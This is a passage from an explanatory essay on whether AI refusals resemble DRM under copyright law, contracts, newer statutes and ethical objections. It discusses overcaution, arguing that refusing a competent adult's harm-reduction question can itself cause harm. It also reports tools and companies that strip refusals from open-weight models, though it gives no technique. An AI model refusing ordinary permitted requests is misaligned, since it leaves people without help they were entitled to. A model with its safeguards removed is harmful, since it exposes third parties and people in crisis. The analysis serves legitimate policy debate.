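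In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it would recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions, and it sorted the remaining requests into ten classes. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters until 7 December to submit evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027. Renewed exemptions will last until October 2030.

### Whether a refusal is an access control

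Section 1201 applies only if there is a copyrighted work, a measure that controls access to it, and a key or process that the owner has authorised for gaining access. AI restrictions do not clearly meet any of these conditions.

| | Encrypted DVD | Refusals in open weights | Filters on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted work | The film | Unsettled | Perhaps some of the software |
| Control over access to it | Yes | Unlikely, as the user has the whole file | Doubtful, as the user may never reach it |
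| Authorised key or process | Yes | None | Apparently none |

The middle column goes beyond what the Copyright Office decided, but an older case supports it. The printer company Lexmark tried to use section 1201 against a firm whose chips let rival toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers. A federal appeals court ruled against Lexmark in 2004, partly because anyone who bought a printer could read the program in its memory directly. The court compared Lexmark's cartridge check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. Someone who downloads open weights can likewise read every number in the file, even if the model refuses to answer their question.

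The outcome might be different for the encrypted weights and approved chips described earlier, because a user would need a key to get at the weights. That is much closer to how a DVD works. Even then, a court would have to find that the weights are a copyrighted work.

If refusals do fall outside section 1201, people who remove them, whether for research or for other reasons, face one less legal risk. By contrast, 321 Studios openly sold software for copying DVDs until federal courts stopped it in 2004, and it closed the same year. On 31 August 2026 Abliteration, a Californian start-up, launched a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company promotes its products as AI that "doesn't say no".

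### Contracts and newer laws

A developer can also put its restrictions in a contract. Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that these terms are much weaker than they look. A licence gives permission for something the owner could otherwise forbid. If weights are largely not copyrightable, as Henderson and Lemley believe, there may be nothing to license. A contract can sometimes bind people anyway, but some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. A person who finds a model's answers posted online has not agreed to the developer's terms, and someone who gets an altered model from a stranger may not have either.

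As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms, and developers had only suspended accounts. Licences for open image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost universally prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent. Many users made them anyway, and a public official, the San Francisco City Attorney, sued some of the websites involved.

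Henderson and Lemley see advantages in this weakness, since enforceable terms could discourage research and competition. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are harmful and restrict those. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, follows that approach. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, whether or not the model had safeguards.

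Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced the same year, included an offence that applies to an AI model itself if it was made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse. The offence resembles section 1201's ban on tools, except that it depends on the model's purpose and not on whether anyone bypassed a technical protection.

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers the removal of a safeguard, though not the removal of refusals. It requires certain developers to put hidden marks in AI-generated content that identify its source, and to oblige licensees to keep the marking feature. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it avoids some of the doubts about private contracts. But the developer still has to find out who disabled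 the marks, which is difficult once a model has been passed on anonymously several times.

The European Union regulates some people who modify general-purpose models, but only when the change is large. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model counts as a new provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals can take minutes on one machine, so it would fall far below that threshold.

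Recent proposals in Congress focus on models and their developers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. The draft would override state AI laws, possibly including California's. A shutdown order can be very effective against a hosted model, as Anthropic's customers learned in June, but it cannot disable copies on people's own disks, so the power to block an open-weight model is useful mainly before anyone downloads it.

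### Who may restrict whom

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, objects to the restrictions themselves. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, he said that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that the result is a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

His second argument has some basis, since selected organisations had Mythos months before anyone could use Fable, and OpenAI runs models internally with their refusals reduced. But Heretic works only on weights that people can already download, so it doesn't give the public the strongest hosted models and leaves most of that inequality in place.

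Doctorow objects to machines that disobey their owners. Any general-purpose computer can run any program, and nobody knows how to build one that can run all programs except the harmful ones. Companies that want such a computer therefore build one that can run the forbidden program but blocks it. In Doctorow's view, such a machine treats its owner as a potential attacker and obeys whoever controls the lock. His example is Apple, which used its control over apps to block privacy tools in China under government pressure.

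Doctorow's objection applies far better to a sealed chip that runs only approved models than to a downloaded model with refusal training. The downloaded model seems to fit this description because it declines requests it is able to answer, but its owner can alter it, delete it or run a different one, and the computer won't prevent this. He has less against an appliance that lacks an ability, and a model trained on filtered data is closer to that. Data filtering, the safeguard that has best resisted removal from open weights, is therefore also the one his principle gives him least reason to oppose.

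The main reply to both men is that DRM protects a seller's income from the buyer, while an AI model's refusals can also protect people who had no part in the transaction. When someone copies a film, the companies that chose to sell it lose money, whereas the victim of a poisoning or a phone scam never agreed to any terms. This is a good reason to accept limits on an AI model that would be excessive for a film, but it applies to only some of AI companies' restrictions. Their bans on using a model's answers to train a competitor protect income, as DRM does, and Henderson and Lemley expect those clauses to fare even worse in court than the ones against harmful use. Some DRM-like technology also protects third parties. Anti-cheating software in online games restricts each player to protect the others, although Doctorow opposes giving it control of the player's computer.

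The reply also doesn't settle who should draw the line. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic, which has never released such a model, did not. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. A company that sells access to hosted models profits if open ones become harder to release. Its safety arguments could still be right, but its commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to draw the line.

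Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that a developer can open different components of an AI system to different degrees, including its weights, system prompts and operating records. A company could keep its weights private and still publish the instructions it gives the model and records of how it applies its rules. Outsiders could then see and challenge what it forbids, which would address part of Weidmann's complaint without releasing an unrestricted model.

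### When only the user is at risk

Suppose an adult who lives alone has decided to take a recreational drug and asks a model which other substances would make it more dangerous. No third party needs protecting, so the main reply to Weidmann and Doctorow gives the developer no reason to refuse. Refusing could even harm the person by sending them to a less reliable source.

DRM has a similar case in patients who want to read the data from their own medical implants. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress granted them an exemption from section 1201, a law written to protect sellers, in a situation where the people breaking the lock had the most to lose. The only exemption the Copyright Office has reopened for full argument in the current round concerns repairs to medical devices, where a mistake can injure someone who had no say in the repair.

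Although Ng criticizes guardrails, he thinks models should refuse to give detailed directions for self-harm. That position needs a reason other than protecting third parties, and John Stuart Mill supplied one in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may restrain a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. But he thought a bystander could seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time for a warning, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the bystander may only warn the person, unless the person is a child or unable to think clearly.

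By that standard, the model should warn the adult about the drug and then answer. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to think clearly, so a refusal that points them to help is justified for their own sake. But a model often cannot distinguish between these two users, or determine whether the user is a child. A provider that errs towards refusal will insult some competent adults, but erring towards answering may contribute to a death.

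Removing refusals can change a model's tone as well as the information it gives. Samuel Hunter is a researcher at NCITE, a counter-terrorism research consortium that hosted a demonstration of altered models for members of Congress. In the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, he said some of these models respond to a dangerous plan with bubbly enthusiasm. He worries about the effect on someone who has no one else to talk to.

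Even a weak safeguard may protect a person in crisis. Acute suicidal crises often pass, so a refusal that takes an evening's work to remove could last long enough, although it would hardly delay a patient attacker. A competent adult who objects to the refusal can still remove it from an open-weight model. This compromise between protection and freedom becomes weaker as ready-made altered models become easier to find, because a person in crisis can then download one in minutes.
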